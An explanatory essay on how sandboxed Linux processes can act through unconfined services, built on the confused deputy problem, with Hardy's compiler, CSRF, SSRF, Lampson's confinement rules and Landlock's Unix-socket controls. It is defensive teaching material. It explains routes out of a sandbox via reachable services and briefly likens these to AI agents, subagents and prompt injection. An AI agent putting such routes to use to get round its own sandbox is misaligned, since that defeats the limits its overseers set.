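# Confused deputies and sandboxed processes that act through unconfined services

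## Processes, services and inherited restrictions

A sandbox is a set of limits that an operating system enforces on a running program, usually because the program or the data it handles may be hostile or faulty. The limits can cover the files the program opens, the network addresses it contacts and the kinds of request it may make of the operating system. Every program it starts inherits these limits, but programs already running elsewhere on the machine do not. Many of those programs exist to do work on request, such as printing documents, storing passwords or installing software. A sandboxed program that can reach one of them may be able to get it to do something that the sandbox prevents the sandboxed program from doing itself. This is closely related to an older problem, the confused deputy, which is a program that holds rights from more than one source and uses the wrong rights when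 it serves a request.

The details below are how Linux works. Windows, macOS and Android have counterparts to most of them.

### What the kernel checks

A process is a running program. The same program can run several times at once, each time as a separate process with its own memory. A process mostly executes instructions directly on the processor, which is fast, but some operations have to stay under central control. OSTEP's *Mechanism*, a chapter of the textbook *Operating Systems: Three Easy Pieces*, gives the example of a process that must be able to read from a disk without gaining complete control over the system. Usually, only the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disk, the network and other hardware directly. To use this hardware, a process makes a system call, a request that passes control to the kernel.

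When a process makes a system call, the kernel can refuse it. In *Access Control*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Reiher describes a process that tries to open a file for reading and writing. The kernel first checks its own record of the process to see which user owns it. It then looks for that user in the file's access control list, which specifies who may use the file and how. If the entry allows reading but not writing, the call fails with an error. Most Unix-like systems compress the list into nine bits, which specify whether the file's owner, one group of users and everybody else may read, write and execute the file.

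The check therefore depends on the identity of the calling process, not on the reason for the call or whether a message from another program prompted it.

The access check also happens only once for each opened file. After a successful open, as Reiher explains, Linux attaches a small record to the process of what it may do with the file, and checks later reads and writes only against that record. The process refers to the record by a number, the file descriptor. A process that already has a file open can therefore keep using it even if someone tightens the file's access list afterwards.

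Root, the administrator's account, is largely exempt from these checks. A process running as root can read or change almost any file on the machine. Programs that manage the system often run as root because they need that access, so it matters what they will do at another program's request.

### Why a sandbox has to bind children

A Linux process traditionally starts another with the system call fork, which, according to the Linux manual pages' *fork(2)*, creates a new process by duplicating the one that calls it. The original is called the parent and the duplicate is called the child. The child has its own process number and separate memory, but it starts as a near-exact copy of the parent, with copies of the parent's open file descriptors. The child usually then calls execve, another system call, which replaces the program it is running with a different one. For example, when someone types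 a command in a terminal, the command interpreter forks, and the child uses execve to run the command.

The child also takes on its parent's user identity and all of that user's privileges. This is convenient because the command can open the user's files, but a program the user has just downloaded can open them too. Reiher notes that access control lists make it hard to give a child only some of its parent's privileges. Someone has to create a new user account with fewer rights and edit the lists to match, or extend the access control system itself.

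Sandboxes extend a process's restrictions to the processes it creates. One example is Landlock, a Linux feature with which an ordinary program can restrict itself. The program gives the kernel a set of rules, for instance that it may read files under one directory and write nowhere, and the kernel then applies them on top of its usual check. The rules can only refuse what the usual check would have allowed. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the feature's official documentation, guarantees that the restrictions hold for every child the process creates afterwards, and that restrictions can be added but not removed.

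If the limits applied only to the process that accepted them, a program barred from writing in the user's home directory could start a child process with the user's identity and no limits, and the child could write there. The child could be one of the small utilities for copying and deleting files that come with every Unix machine. Such a sandbox would stop only programs that did all their work themselves. Inheritance prevents this by giving any process started by a restricted process the same restrictions, which also pass to the child's own children. Landlock shares this rule with Linux's system call filters. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that the filters on a process also apply to any child processes.

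Some program files carry a setuid mark, which makes the program run with the identity of the file's owner, often root, no matter who starts it. Starting a program could therefore bring in privileges that the parent process never had. Since version 3.5, Linux has let any process set a flag on itself to prevent this. Once the flag is set, starting a program gives the process no privileges it lacked before. Children inherit the flag, and nothing can unset it. Landlock requires unprivileged processes to set it. But according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, the flag covers only privileges gained by starting a program, not those gained in other ways.

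The other leak comes from files that are already open. Landlock's file restrictions do not apply to files that a process opened before it entered the sandbox, because the kernel checks access when a file is opened. A process cannot obtain a new descriptor by guessing. According to lecture slides on UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, it can get one from another process only by inheriting it or by having the other process deliberately pass it on. A launcher can therefore limit this leak by closing any descriptors the child should not have.

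A container applies isolation of this kind to a whole group of processes. Docker, which makes a widely used container system, says that processes in a container cannot see or affect processes in other containers or on the host machine, and that each container gets its own network setup and a limited share of resources such as memory. Docker's software also withholds most of root's powers from containers by default, so a process running as root in a container can do far less than root on the host.

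In all of these arrangements, child processes inherit their parents' restrictions. An unrelated process on the same machine keeps whatever rights it had.

### Services and the sockets that lead to them

Many of the unrelated processes are services. The Linux manual page *daemon(7)* defines a daemon, the Unix name for a service, as a background process that supervises the system or provides functions to other processes. Examples include print servers and the Docker daemon, which creates containers and normally runs as root.

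A service usually does not descend from the programs that use it. Ordinary processes on a Linux machine descend from the init system, which starts at boot and then starts the services. On many machines the init system is systemd. It starts some services at boot and others in response to events, such as the Bluetooth service when somebody plugs in Bluetooth hardware or the print server when a document enters the queue. Each service starts with no leftover file descriptors and a sanitized set of environment variables, the settings that a process normally inherits from its parent. Older services had to arrange this themselves. They forked twice and let the intermediate process exit, so that the remaining process became a child of the init system.

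This design makes sense because a service that works for every program on the machine should not behave differently depending on which of them were running when it started. But the clean start also means that a caller's sandbox does not extend to the service.

This holds even when the caller causes the service to start. Under socket activation, the init system sets up the service's communication endpoint in advance and can wait for the first message before starting the service. If a restricted process sends that message, the init system is still the service's parent, so the service inherits any restrictions from the init system, not from the restricted process.

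The endpoint is a Unix socket, which connects processes on the same machine and usually appears as a path in the file system. On Linux, a process needs write permission on the socket to connect to it, according to the *unix(7)* manual page. Once connected, the two processes exchange messages in whatever format the service's programmers chose. The kernel delivers the bytes without interpreting them, so it does not distinguish a request to print a page from a request to delete a folder.

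A service can get from the kernel the process number, user and group of the process at the other end of a connected socket. None of these shows whether that process is sandboxed. A restricted process and the same user's unrestricted text editor will show the same user and group. The service could find out more by looking up the process number or, on systems that give processes security labels, by requesting the label, but it does so only if its programmers provided for it.

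### A small example

Suppose a user runs a document converter in a sandbox that lets it read the documents it needs and write to a single temporary folder. The converter starts a child process to handle images, which inherits these limits. On the same machine, a note-taking service runs under the user's account with no sandbox. It started when the user logged in, listens on a Unix socket, and adds a line of text to the user's notes file on request.

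The child tries to open the notes file for writing. The user owns both the child and the file, so the ordinary check would allow the call, but the sandbox rules do not include the file and the kernel refuses. The child then connects to the note-taking service. The kernel allows the connection because the user has write permission on the socket and the sandbox in this example has no rule about sockets. The child sends the service a line of text to add. The service, working as designed, opens the notes file for writing. The kernel checks the process making this call, which is unrestricted and belongs to the file's owner, so it allows the call and the service adds the line to the file.

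The kernel followed its rules in every decision. The only successful request to open the notes file came from the service, and nothing in that request connected it to the restricted child. But the user set up the sandbox to stop the converter from altering files outside one folder, and the converter's child has now altered the notes file, which is outside that folder, through the service.

Landlock had this gap until 2026. In *landlock*, the cover letter to a proposed change in the Linux kernel, Noack (2026) wrote that processes under Landlock could still connect to Unix sockets that had a path in the file system. He called this a "surprising gap" and warned that it allowed escape from the sandbox wherever a service offered to run commands. This is much worse than a line in a notes file, because such a service will do nearly anything its own account can do. The change added a new access right.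 When a sandbox withholds it, the kernel blocks connections to sockets created outside the sandbox, but processes inside can still reach services started there. By October 2026, Salaün listed the right as available from the ninth version of Landlock's programming interface.

In the example, a sandbox that withheld this right would have prevented the child from connecting to the socket. Some programs need outside services, though, so the new rule lets whoever writes the sandbox's rules list particular sockets as exceptions. If the converter has a legitimate reason to use the note-taking service, the service's socket goes on the list, and the kernel again does not control what the converter asks the service to write.

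Computer scientists distinguish a process's permission, which is what it may do directly, from its authority, which is everything it can cause to happen. The kernel's check in the example deals with permission. If services outside the sandbox will act for a restricted process, something has to decide which of its requests they should carry out and with whose rights. It is not obvious whether that decision belongs in the kernel, the sandbox's rules, the service, or the form of the request itself.

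The same question comes up with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to do things such as edit files and run commands. An agent may hand part of its task to a subagent, a second AI model that it directs. Both act through tool calls, which are structured messages that name a tool and supply its arguments. Ordinary software then carries out these calls. Both models are also open to prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a web page or other material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its user. Many of their tools come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. These servers may run outside the agent's sandbox or on another company's computers.

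## Hardy's compiler and the definition of a confused deputy

The question of whose rights a program should use when it acts for somebody else is older than Linux and its sandboxes. Norm Hardy encountered it at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the paper that introduced the term, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier, with some inessential details changed.

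### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers shared a machine whose operating system protected files much as Unix does. They could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A customer started it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT", where SYSX was a directory and FORT was the compiler's file in it. The customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler ran with the customer's rights, so it could write this output wherever the customer could.

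Tymshare's staff also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to collect statistics and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT, a name they built into the compiler. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license", a mark on its program file that let it write to files in its own directory no matter who ran it. The license was similar to the setuid mark on Unix, except that it added to the customer's rights instead of replacing them.

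SYSX also held the billing information, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a home files license. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing information with debugging output.

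### Why checking the name does not help

Hardy considered several ways to fix the problem by having the compiler check the file name before opening the file, and rejected them all. The compiler could refuse any name that points to another directory, but customers had good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want the output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to modify the compiler for each new one.

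These checks share a weakness. Whether the compiler should write to a file depends on what the customer is allowed to do with it, and the file's name doesn't contain that information.

Hardy did not blame the debugging code either. It was correct when written and became wrong when the staff granted the license, although nobody had edited it. To notice this in advance, someone would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change would not have been clear. Other programs on the system had similar trouble. Each new clause that allowed some category of access created security problems in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

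A narrower license would not have solved the problem, even though the compiler needed to write only one file and got a whole directory. Hardy left it to the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem, but he pointed out that the statistics file needs protection. Suppose the staff had used an access list to let the compiler write to (SYSX)STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A customer who named the billing file would get an error, but one who named the statistics file would still overwrite the statistics, because the compiler has to be able to write to that file to do its job.

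Later writers often tell a version of the story in which the compiler keeps the billing records itself. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use this version in *Capability Myths Demolished* and acknowledge in a footnote that they have simplified the original. Their compiler needs permission to write to the billing file but uses it for the wrong purpose. This change makes the story less historically accurate, but it clarifies the argument because nobody can blame the loss on an overly generous license.

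### Switching hats

Tymshare fixed the problem by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could use its own license to open the statistics file and the customer's rights to open the file for debugging output. A request to write debugging output to (SYSX)BILL would then fail unless the customer had legitimate access to SYSX, and the compiler would not need a list of sensitive files.

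The call worked for the compiler but did not generalize well. Some applications needed more than two authorities. A program that combined files from two customers, for instance, would need one for each customer and another for its own files. The system also had kinds of authority that did not concern files and used their own mechanisms, and Hardy saw no obvious way to extend the call to them. The call required changes in more than one part of the system. It also protects only programs whose authors remember to use it in the right places. Hardy concluded that the whole design should rest on capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify an object and grant the right to use it.

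### The definition

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It carries some authority from each and has no way to keep the two apart.

Designation means identifying the object a program should act on, for instance by file name or web address. Ambient authority applies automatically when a program designates an object, without the program specifying which right it is using. Miller and colleagues describe it as authority that a program exercises but does not select. Opening a file on Unix works this way, because the kernel decides whether to allow access based on the program's identity, and the program presents no credential for that file.

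A program can become a confused deputy under three conditions:

1. It has authority from at least two sources.
2. It accepts requests that designate an object for it to act on.
3. It has no means of specifying which authority it is using for an action, so the system accepts any that is sufficient.

The confusion happens when one party designates an object and the program's action on it succeeds only because of authority that another party gave the program for a different purpose. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate web browsers, similarly describes the error as a deputy combining authority from one source with a designation from another without checking that they belong together.

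Removing any one of the conditions would have saved Tymshare's billing file. Without the license, the compiler would have had only the customer's rights, and the operating system would have refused the request. If the compiler had always written debugging output to a fixed file of its own, the customer could not have designated another. The hat-switching call let the compiler specify an authority, but a program must still use such a call carefully. As Miller and colleagues point out, a program that tries all its rights in turn until one works can still become a confused deputy.

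Other definitions drop some of these conditions. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems, requires only that a user who lacks some privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and that the deputy uses the privilege as a result. This covers the loss of the billing file, but it also covers every ordinary run of the compiler, because each customer who compiled a program caused the compiler to write to the statistics file, which the customer could not write to directly. Under this definition, most useful services would count as confused, since people generally call a service to do something they cannot do themselves.

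Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, ran into the same difficulty in a more formal setting. They model a program as a series of steps that run with different parties' authority, with a gap where an attacker can insert any code. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for each storage location the attacker wants to change, either the location ends up with the same content whatever code the attacker inserts, or the attacker could have written that content there directly.

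Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler records a charge in the billing file, and the charge can depend on the length of the customer's source code. The customer therefore influences a file without having permission to write to it, and the program fails the test even when nothing has gone wrong. To allow for this, they let programmers mark a step as endorsed, which excludes it from the test and records that the deputy is acting for somebody else on purpose. Hardy's compiler had no way to express this intention.

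Their definition is also broader than Hardy's because it includes cases in which the attacker controls what the deputy writes but not where, such as a web server that copies a visitor's text into a protected database. In Hardy's example, the customer chose the file. The note-taking service described earlier adds a line of text for a sandboxed program, but always to the same notes file. Rajani and colleagues would count this as an attack unless the service's programmers had endorsed the step. Under the narrower definition, the service is not a confused deputy, because the sandboxed program does not choose where the text goes.

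The narrower definition is better for choosing a repair because it identifies the link between designation and authority as what has to change. But it is hard to check automatically. In *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Miller 2019), a post to a mailing list about capabilities, Mark Miller wrote that he knew of no automated system for spotting likely cases. He suspected this was related to the fact that most formal models of access control cannot express the problem. A table of which program may write to which file would show that Tymshare's compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, but it would not distinguish the overwriting from permitted use.

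### Related problems with different repairs

Hardy called the Trojan horse the companion problem. A Trojan horse is a program that appears useful but secretly misuses the authority of the person who runs it. Tymshare's compiler received the authority of the customer who started it, so a malicious compiler could have deleted that customer's files. A confused deputy need not be malicious, and its caller benefits from authority that belongs to the program. Limiting the authority a program receives from its caller helps against a Trojan horse, but it would not have saved the billing file, because the compiler's authority over that file came from the license.

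Some services offer their full power to any caller by design. The note-taking service is a mild example, and the Docker daemon, which has root access, is a much more serious one. Such a service uses its authority for the kind of action its operator intended, but someone who was not supposed to have that power can reach it. Separating the service's authority from the caller's does not help if the service was never meant to apply the caller's. The operator has to restrict who can connect, or the programmers have to add a check on which requests each caller may make.

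An attacker can also take over a service through a software flaw. For example, a memory-handling bug may let a specially constructed message run as code inside the service. The attacker can then use all of the service's authority for actions its programmers never wrote. Correcting the flaw prevents this, and giving the service less authority limits the damage. No attacker took over the compiler at Tymshare, which wrote debugging output to the file the customer named, as its code specified.

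These problems can occur together on one machine, and an attacker may not care which one applies. The difference matters to whoever has to fix the machine, because correcting every memory error in the compiler would have left the billing file as exposed as before.

### Forged requests from a browser

Cross-site request forgery is probably the best-known confused deputy on the web. When a user logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that the site can recognize the user. But a page from a different site can also make the browser send a request to the first one, and browsers have traditionally attached the cookie to that request too. If the first site is a bank, a stranger's page can choose the amount and recipient of a payment and have the browser send the instruction with the user's valid cookie,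 which the stranger never needs to see.

IETF's *Cookies* (2026), a draft standard from the organization that maintains many of the internet's protocols, attributes this to cookies being a form of ambient authority. The web address designates what the request is for, the cookie authorizes it, and the two can come from different parties. This closely fits the definition of a confused deputy. The browser holds authority from the user's logins but also acts for pages that lack it. A page designates the address and content of a request, and in the traditional design the browser had no way to specify whether it was sending the request for the user or for a stranger's page.

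In the classic repair, the site supplies the missing information by putting a large random value in its own forms and rejecting submissions without it. Another site's page cannot normally read the value, so its requests fail. Valsorda notes in *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (August 2025) that this requires developers to add the value to all their forms. He recommends a newer method in which the browser reports whether a request came from the same site or another one, and the server rejects requests from other sites that would change something. All major browsers have supported this since 2023. Willison (2026) replaced the random values with this method in Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing data.

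Another repair resembles Hardy's hat-switching call even more closely. A site can mark its cookies so that the browser leaves them out of most of the risky requests that other sites initiate. The browser then uses the user's authority only when the user's own dealings with the site require it. Some browser makers tried to make this the default for all cookies, but Valsorda says the attempt mostly failed because it broke too much, especially systems that let people log in to one site through another. Tymshare had similar trouble when it tightened its rules for opening files.

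### Forged requests from a server

In server-side request forgery, the program that sends the request is a web server. Servers often have good reasons to fetch an address that a user supplies. *SSRF vs Developers* (Johns, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025) mentions link previews, for which a server has to retrieve the linked page, and webhooks, which are messages that a web service sends to an address chosen by a user. This is dangerous because, as *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) explains, the server can often reach internal services and administrative pages that the user cannot. *Server Side Request Forgery*, a university course chapter, gives the example of a document upload feature that accepts a web address. A user supplies an address inside the server's own environment that leads to a store of security credentials.

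The user designates the address, and the server's place on the network is an ambient authority because an internal service may answer any request from inside the network. The second and third conditions therefore hold, but the first holds only loosely. Tymshare's compiler had the customer's rights available and used the license instead. A web server usually receives no network access from its user and makes every request with its own, so it lacks the authority it should have used rather than confusing it with another.

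MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers this case more easily. It defines the weakness as a failure to preserve the original source of a request before forwarding it, so that the forwarding program appears to be the source. Here, the internal service receives a request from the server with no sign of the user behind it. The entry does not require two authorities. It describes the error well from the receiving program's side, but gives less guidance on which authority the server should have used.

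Operators can try to block forbidden addresses, but this has the same drawback as checking for sensitive files in SYSX, since they must update the list whenever a new internal service appears. A more lasting fix is to fetch the addresses users supply from a separate machine that can reach only the public internet. The server then has less authority to use on users' behalf, and requests for internal addresses fail.

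## Why restricting a process does not limit what it can cause

Moving the fetches to a separate machine works because it limits what a user can cause through the server, not just what the user can do directly. A sandbox usually limits only what a process does directly. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) proposed a rule that also covers the programs a restricted process calls, fifteen years before Hardy's paper.

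### Lampson's rules for confinement

Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the program a "service", but it corresponds to a sandboxed process, because the customer distrusts it and wants to restrict it.

The borrowed program can leak the customer's data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file in its owner's directory or sending it to a process that the owner controls. Other leaks are harder to spot. Suppose the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The borrowed program can then open and close a file that it may only read, while a second program keeps trying to open the same file for writing. Each success or failure reveals one bit of the customer's data to the second program's owner. The borrowed program can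 also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can measure the effect on the machine's speed.

Lampson first considered total isolation, a rule under which a confined program may not call any other program. A call is any transfer of control that the program causes, so the rule also forbids requests to the kernel. Lampson judged this "quite impractical". A program that cannot make system calls cannot even open a file. The kernel also does some work for a program without an explicit request, such as fetching parts of its memory from disk, and this affects the machine's speed.

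The second rule, transitivity, allows a confined program to call other programs, but any that the customer does not trust must be confined as well. Trust here means only that the customer believes the program will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it. The kernel has to be trusted in this sense because nothing can confine it.

Lampson wrote about leaked data, but someone who sandboxes a document converter may worry more about what it changes. Data can leak through any effect that another program can observe, such as a change in the machine's speed. But a change in speed cannot delete a file unless some program deletes files in response to it. Anyone who wants to prevent unwanted actions can therefore concentrate on programs that act on requests, which makes part of the problem easier.

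Trust becomes harder to justify, though, because a service might keep every secret and still delete whatever file a caller names. A program that Lampson's customer could trust may therefore be dangerous to call. Confining the service is also less useful. A confined spelling checker can still check spelling, but if a converter may not use the printer, a print service under the same restrictions cannot print. Services often exist to do things that their callers cannot, so in practice what a restricted process can cause depends heavily on how each service behaves.

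### Programs a process starts and programs it calls

Inheritance covers the programs a process starts, while Lampson's transitivity rule covers the programs it calls. In the earlier example, the converter's child called the note-taking service but did not start it, so inheritance places no requirement on the service. Lampson's rule would require somebody either to trust the service or to confine it.

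Arch Linux's copy of the systemd manual describes this limit for a setting that turns on the no-new-privileges flag. The setting affects a service's own processes and any they fork, directly or indirectly, but not processes that other programs start at the service's request. The manual's examples of such programs include two scheduling tools, a tool that has systemd start a program, and any service that accepts messages from other processes.

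The kernel could enforce transitivity by applying a caller's restrictions to every service that accepts its connection. With a mechanism like Landlock, this would soon break the services, because Landlock restrictions are permanent. A print service that accepted one job from a sandboxed converter would keep the converter's restrictions while serving everybody else. Unexpected restrictions can also create new security problems. Salaün warns that if a sandbox leaves the no-new-privileges flag unset, a process inside it can start a setuid program, which then runs with elevated privileges under restrictions its programmers did not plan for. Salaün calls such programs potential confused deputies.

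Landlock does come close to transitivity in two places. One is its restriction on debugging. A process that debugs another can inspect and alter it, and so potentially use its rights. Landlock lets a sandboxed process debug only processes in the same sandbox or in one nested inside it, which can have no rights that the debugging process lacks.

The other is the 2026 rule for Unix sockets, which always allows connections within a sandbox. In design notes that Iwashima (2026) quotes in a review of *Control pathname UNIX domain socket resolution by path*, Noack explains that these connections should be "expected and harmless". The list of exceptions for outside services resembles Lampson's group of trusted programs, but the kernel does not check whether a service on the list is trustworthy.

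### Permission and authority

The distinction between permission and authority comes from Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006), on combining programs that may not trust each other. Miller adapted it from Bishop and Snyder's work on how information moves through a system.

In Miller's example, Alice and Bob are programs. Alice has permission to write to the Unix password file. Bob does not, but has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob requests, Bob has authority to write to the file. If Alice ignores Bob's messages, Bob has no such authority, even though the permissions are the same. Bob's authority therefore depends on Alice's behavior as well as on what the kernel allows, and a list of permissions does not include that behavior.

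Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, formally defined permission and authority in a small programming language whose programs consist of objects, which are bundles of data with operations attached. An object has permission to use another if it holds a direct reference to it. Roughly, an object has authority over another if, using only objects it has permission to use, it can call an operation that changes the other object's data. Koepe (2019) restates both definitions in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*.

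Koepe illustrates this with four objects:

- Object a stores a number.
- Object b has a reference to a and an operation that adds one to the number, so it has both permission and authority over a.
- Object d has a reference to b but not to a. It can change the number by calling b's operation, so it has authority over a without permission.
- Object c has a reference to a, but its only operation does nothing. It has permission without authority.

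Miller would reject the description of c because his definition of authority always includes permission. The formal definition counts only changes that the existing code can make. Miller's definition is safer for judging a sandbox because an attacker may have replaced the code inside it.

Hardy's customer had authority to write to the billing file but no permission to do so (Aarhus University lecture slides, 2023). Hardy attributed this to the compiler having two sources of authority, but a service with only one can also let a client cause effects it has no permission to cause directly.

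The distinction also affects the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the privileges it needs. Miller notes that it is unclear whether "privilege" here means permission or authority. A sandboxed process can have almost no permissions but still have a great deal of authority.

### From ten writable directories to one

A simpler notation, which comes from neither Miller nor Drossopoulou and colleagues, is enough to show the effect of a sandbox. It uses three sets of actions:

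- P(p) is what the kernel allows a process p to do directly.
- D(s,p) is what a service s will do when p asks.
- A(p) is everything that p can cause.

If p can reach services s₁, s₂ and so on, then

A(p) = P(p) ∪ D(s₁,p) ∪ D(s₂,p) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means that the sets are combined and anything that appears in more than one of them counts once.

Suppose a developer keeps ten projects in ten directories. A build program can write to all ten, and it starts a child process to compile one project. The developer doesn't fully trust the child, so the build program puts it in a sandbox that lets it write only to that project's directory. A synchronization service runs outside the sandbox, under the developer's account. A caller sends the service content and names one of the ten directories, and the service writes the content there.

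The sandbox reduces the number of directories the child process can write to directly from ten to one. But the service will still write to all ten at the child's request, so the child can still cause changes in all of them.

| Arrangement | Directories the child can write to directly | Directories the service will write to for the child | Directories in which the child can cause writes |
|---|---|---|---|
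| No sandbox | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sandbox with the service in reach | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Sandbox with the connection blocked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sandbox, and a service that accepts only the child's own directory and a shared one | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the second arrangement, the child could still cause writes in all ten directories even if a tighter sandbox blocked all its direct writes. The parent's permissions do not set an upper limit either. If the service could write to 25 directories and did so for any caller, the child could cause writes in all 25, although its parent can write directly to only ten.

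A count of directories does not show what kind of write a service will make. The synchronization service replaces whole files, but the note-taking service only adds a line to one file. Both give a sandboxed process authority beyond its permissions, but the user might reasonably worry about the first and accept the second.

A process can also make a request without a socket. If the synchronization service follows instructions in any file that appears in the child's project directory, the child can make a request by putting a file there. Lampson's list of leaks included shared files for a similar reason. A process can therefore reach any program that acts on something the process can change.

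### When services call other services

Suppose the synchronization service can also send requests to a backup service, which can write to thirty archive directories that the synchronization service cannot write to directly. The sandbox blocks the child from connecting to the backup service, but the child can still cause changes in the archive if the synchronization service forwards callers' requests. D(s,p) therefore has to include whatever s causes other services to do for p.

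The backup service may be unable to detect this because the kernel identifies only the synchronization service as its caller, not the child that started the request.

One can find an upper limit on the child's authority by following every connection that leads out from the child and adding up the permissions of every program along the way. Here the total is forty directories, ten through the synchronization service and thirty through the backup service. The true figure could be lower, because this calculation assumes that each service will carry out any request its permissions allow. If the synchronization service never forwards a request, the child can cause writes in only ten directories.

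Miller compares several ways of estimating authority. Checking only the current permissions is trivial, but he classes it as unsafe because it misses indirect access. Calculating the exact authority is intractable because it depends on everything the programs might do. Following the connections is easy and never misses a path that uses the system's ordinary means of communication, but it makes many acceptable arrangements look dangerous. For example, if a sandboxed process can reach one service that runs as root, the upper limit on its authority covers almost the whole machine, even if that service only sets the clock.

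Miller prefers a compromise, which is to consider how some programs behave and assume the worst about the rest. If a developer inspects the synchronization service and finds that it never forwards requests, the limit falls from forty directories to ten, and nobody has to inspect the backup service. The lower limit is only as reliable as that inspection.

### The five premises

The argument that a sandbox leaves this gap has five premises:

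1. A sandbox's restrictions pass from a process to the processes it starts.
2. The service does not descend from the restricted process.
3. The restricted process can send the service a request.
4. The service acts on the request.
5. When the service acts, the kernel checks the service's permissions, not the requester's.

If all five premises hold, and the service has a permission that the sandbox withholds, the restricted process can cause something it is not allowed to do directly. This is not always a fault, since a program without access to the printer gets a page printed the same way. But the sandbox's list of permissions does not cover everything the process can cause. Any of the premises can be false on a particular system.

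Restrictions could follow a request instead of descent from the restricted process. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proposes this for distributed systems, building on the earlier *Proof-of-Continuity*. A request begins with a set of rights, and every program that later handles it may use only those rights, even if the program has others. In the earlier example, a request from the converter would not include the right to write to the notes file, so the note-taking service could not use its own right to serve the request.

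This would close the gap, but every program that handles the request would have to carry the set of rights and stay within it, or run on a system that enforced it. Linux services have no common way to do this. Somebody would also have to decide which extra rights a request should carry. For example, Hardy's compiler recorded statistics in a file that customers could not write to, which it could not have done with only the customer's rights. The objection is right that the gap comes from how current sandboxes work and is not inevitable, but the systems people use now still have it.

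A sandboxed program can also start its own copy of a service, which then inherits the program's restrictions. This works well for a spelling checker or an image decoder, because they need little from outside the sandbox. It doesn't work for a service that manages something shared, such as a printer's queue or the user's saved passwords. A private copy of the synchronization service would be safe, but it could write only to the one directory the child can already write to.

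The easiest claim to make false is that the restricted process can reach the service, because the sandbox can block the connection. *Landlock Sandboxing Now Supports More Controls Around Unix Sockets* (Larabel, 2024) reports that Landlock gained control over abstract Unix sockets, which have names but no file system paths, in Linux 6.12. *The first half of the 7.1 merge window* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Linux 7.1 added control over sockets with paths. A sandbox still has to turn both controls on. Blocking Unix sockets also leaves other routes, including network connections on the same machine and files that the service reads, so the objection succeeds only if someone has checked all of them.

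Many services refuse some requests, but they have to base the refusal on the right information. If the note-taking service accepts requests only from its own user, the sandboxed converter will pass the check because that user also owns the converter. A service can protect against a restricted caller if it can detect the restriction, or if it treats every caller as possibly restricted.

Finally, the kernel can sometimes check the requester's rights instead of the service's. A Unix service running as root can temporarily take on a caller's user identity before it opens a file, and the kernel then applies that user's file permissions. This helps when the caller and the service belong to different users. It would not have protected the notes file, because the converter and the note-taking service belong to the same user, and a service that takes on a user's identity does not also take on the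 Landlock restrictions of one of that user's processes. The service's programmers also have to switch identities in the right places, as Tymshare's programmers had to with the hat-switching call.

### Two general repairs

Restricting the process further reduces P(p), but the process can still cause any action that a service will perform for it. The other sets in the formula for A(p) shrink only if the process can reach fewer services or if the services it can reach will do less for it. The two general repairs are therefore to cut the process's connection to the service and to make the service more selective about which requests it carries out.

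The alternatives in the previous section are mostly versions of these two. A private copy of a service helps only if the sandbox also blocks the shared one. Limits attached to a request give the service, or the system around it, a basis for refusing. An operator can also reduce the service's own permissions. If the synchronization service could write to only five directories, the child could cause writes only in those five and its own directory. But the service could no longer write elsewhere for any other caller either.

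**Cutting the connection** is Lampson's total isolation applied to one service at a time. The kernel can enforce it without understanding the messages the service accepts. It also works against chains of services. If the sandbox blocks every route out, the synchronization and backup services can keep communicating with each other, because no request from the child reaches either.

The restricted process also loses the service's legitimate uses, so Landlock allows exceptions. In January 2026, Noack quoted Salaün in *Pathname-based UNIX connect() control* as distinguishing two controls, which Salaün considered complementary. One would keep connections within a sandbox, and the other would mainly allow a sandboxed process to connect to a more privileged service at a particular path. Once the rules allow such a connection, the process regains everything in D(s,p) for that service.

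**Making the service discriminate** lets it accept useful requests and refuse the others. The service has to identify the caller and determine what that caller should be able to cause. It then has to check the details of each request, such as the target directory. If it forwards requests, it has to check those too, or pass on enough information for the next service to check them. This depends on the programmers of every service the process can reach, and a missing check in one service can let the process cause what the others refuse.

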